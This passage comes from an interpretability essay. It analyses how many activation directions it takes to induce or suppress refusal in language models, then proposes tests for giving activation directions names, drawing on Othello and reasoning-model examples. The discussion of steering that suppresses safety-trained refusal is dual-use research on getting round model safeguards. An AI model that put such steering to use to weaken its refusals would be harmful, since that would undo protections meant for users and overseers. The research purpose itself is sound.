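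In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (October 2026) measured how many directions it takes to both induce and suppress refusal in two models. For refusal that comes from safety training, one direction did nearly as well as five, and several different single directions worked about equally well. For refusal in general contexts, such as declining a harmless question because of an instruction, even five directions did not give reliable control.

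The five-dimensional cones and the single sufficient direction are compatible. Suppose a model refuses whenever g·h exceeds a threshold, with

g = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5.

The shortest push that crosses the threshold is along g alone. But each of the five coordinate axes has a cosine of 0.45 with g, so a push 2.2 times as long along any of them has the same effect. Any mixture of the axes with positive weights also works, and these mixtures form a five-dimensional cone even though the model computes only one number.

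Tests that only induce refusal would give the same counts if the model had five separate mechanisms, each able to cause refusal by itself. Finding a five-dimensional cone or one sufficient direction in such tests therefore isn't evidence that the model has the same number of features. The shortfall in general contexts is also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues took those directions from the ends of completed responses. The directions may represent a refusal already written rather than the decision to refuse.

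### When a name is justified

Some directions seem readable. Ward and colleagues reported interpretable activations in their rank-one adapters, which have an advantage over PCA axes because their directions can't be rotated. A single term baᵀ computes one number, aᵀx, from each token, and the weights fix a and b up to scale. With two or more terms in the same matrix, the weights no longer fix the directions, because different sets of terms can add up to the same matrix.

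The Othello model is a stronger case because its directions predict behaviour on new data in detail. Lee and colleagues changed the model's internal record of one square and compared its predicted moves with those that the rules allow on the altered board. The model made almost no errors across 1,000 new positions, even with several squares edited at once. They chose the best steering strengths separately for each position, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would. Still, an arbitrary direction would be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves.

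Few directions from reasoning models have names that make such exact predictions. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and names can meet that standard if researchers write down what they predict before looking at new data. Suppose someone names a direction "checks its work" after finding it in the difference between correct and incorrect solutions. The name should pass at least these tests:

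1. New examples. The projection rises when the model checks a step on unseen problems, and stays low when a character in a word problem says "wait" or "check". AxBench includes similar near misses, such as a word used in another sense.
2. Intervention. Adding the direction makes the model check more steps, including in solutions whose opening words stay the same. If it only makes answers longer or changes the first word, the simpler name is better.
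3. Specificity. The same name doesn't fit differences between two correct runs, or between a model and an unrelated fine-tuned version of it.
4. Reproduction. Another set of problems yields nearly the same direction, and a person who hasn't seen the first label describes it in a similar way.
5. Rotation. Other axes in the same subspace, for example at 45 degrees to the named one, do clearly worse on the first two tests.

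If the rotated axes do just as well, the name describes the whole subspace rather than the individual axis, though the subspace may still be useful for monitoring or steering.
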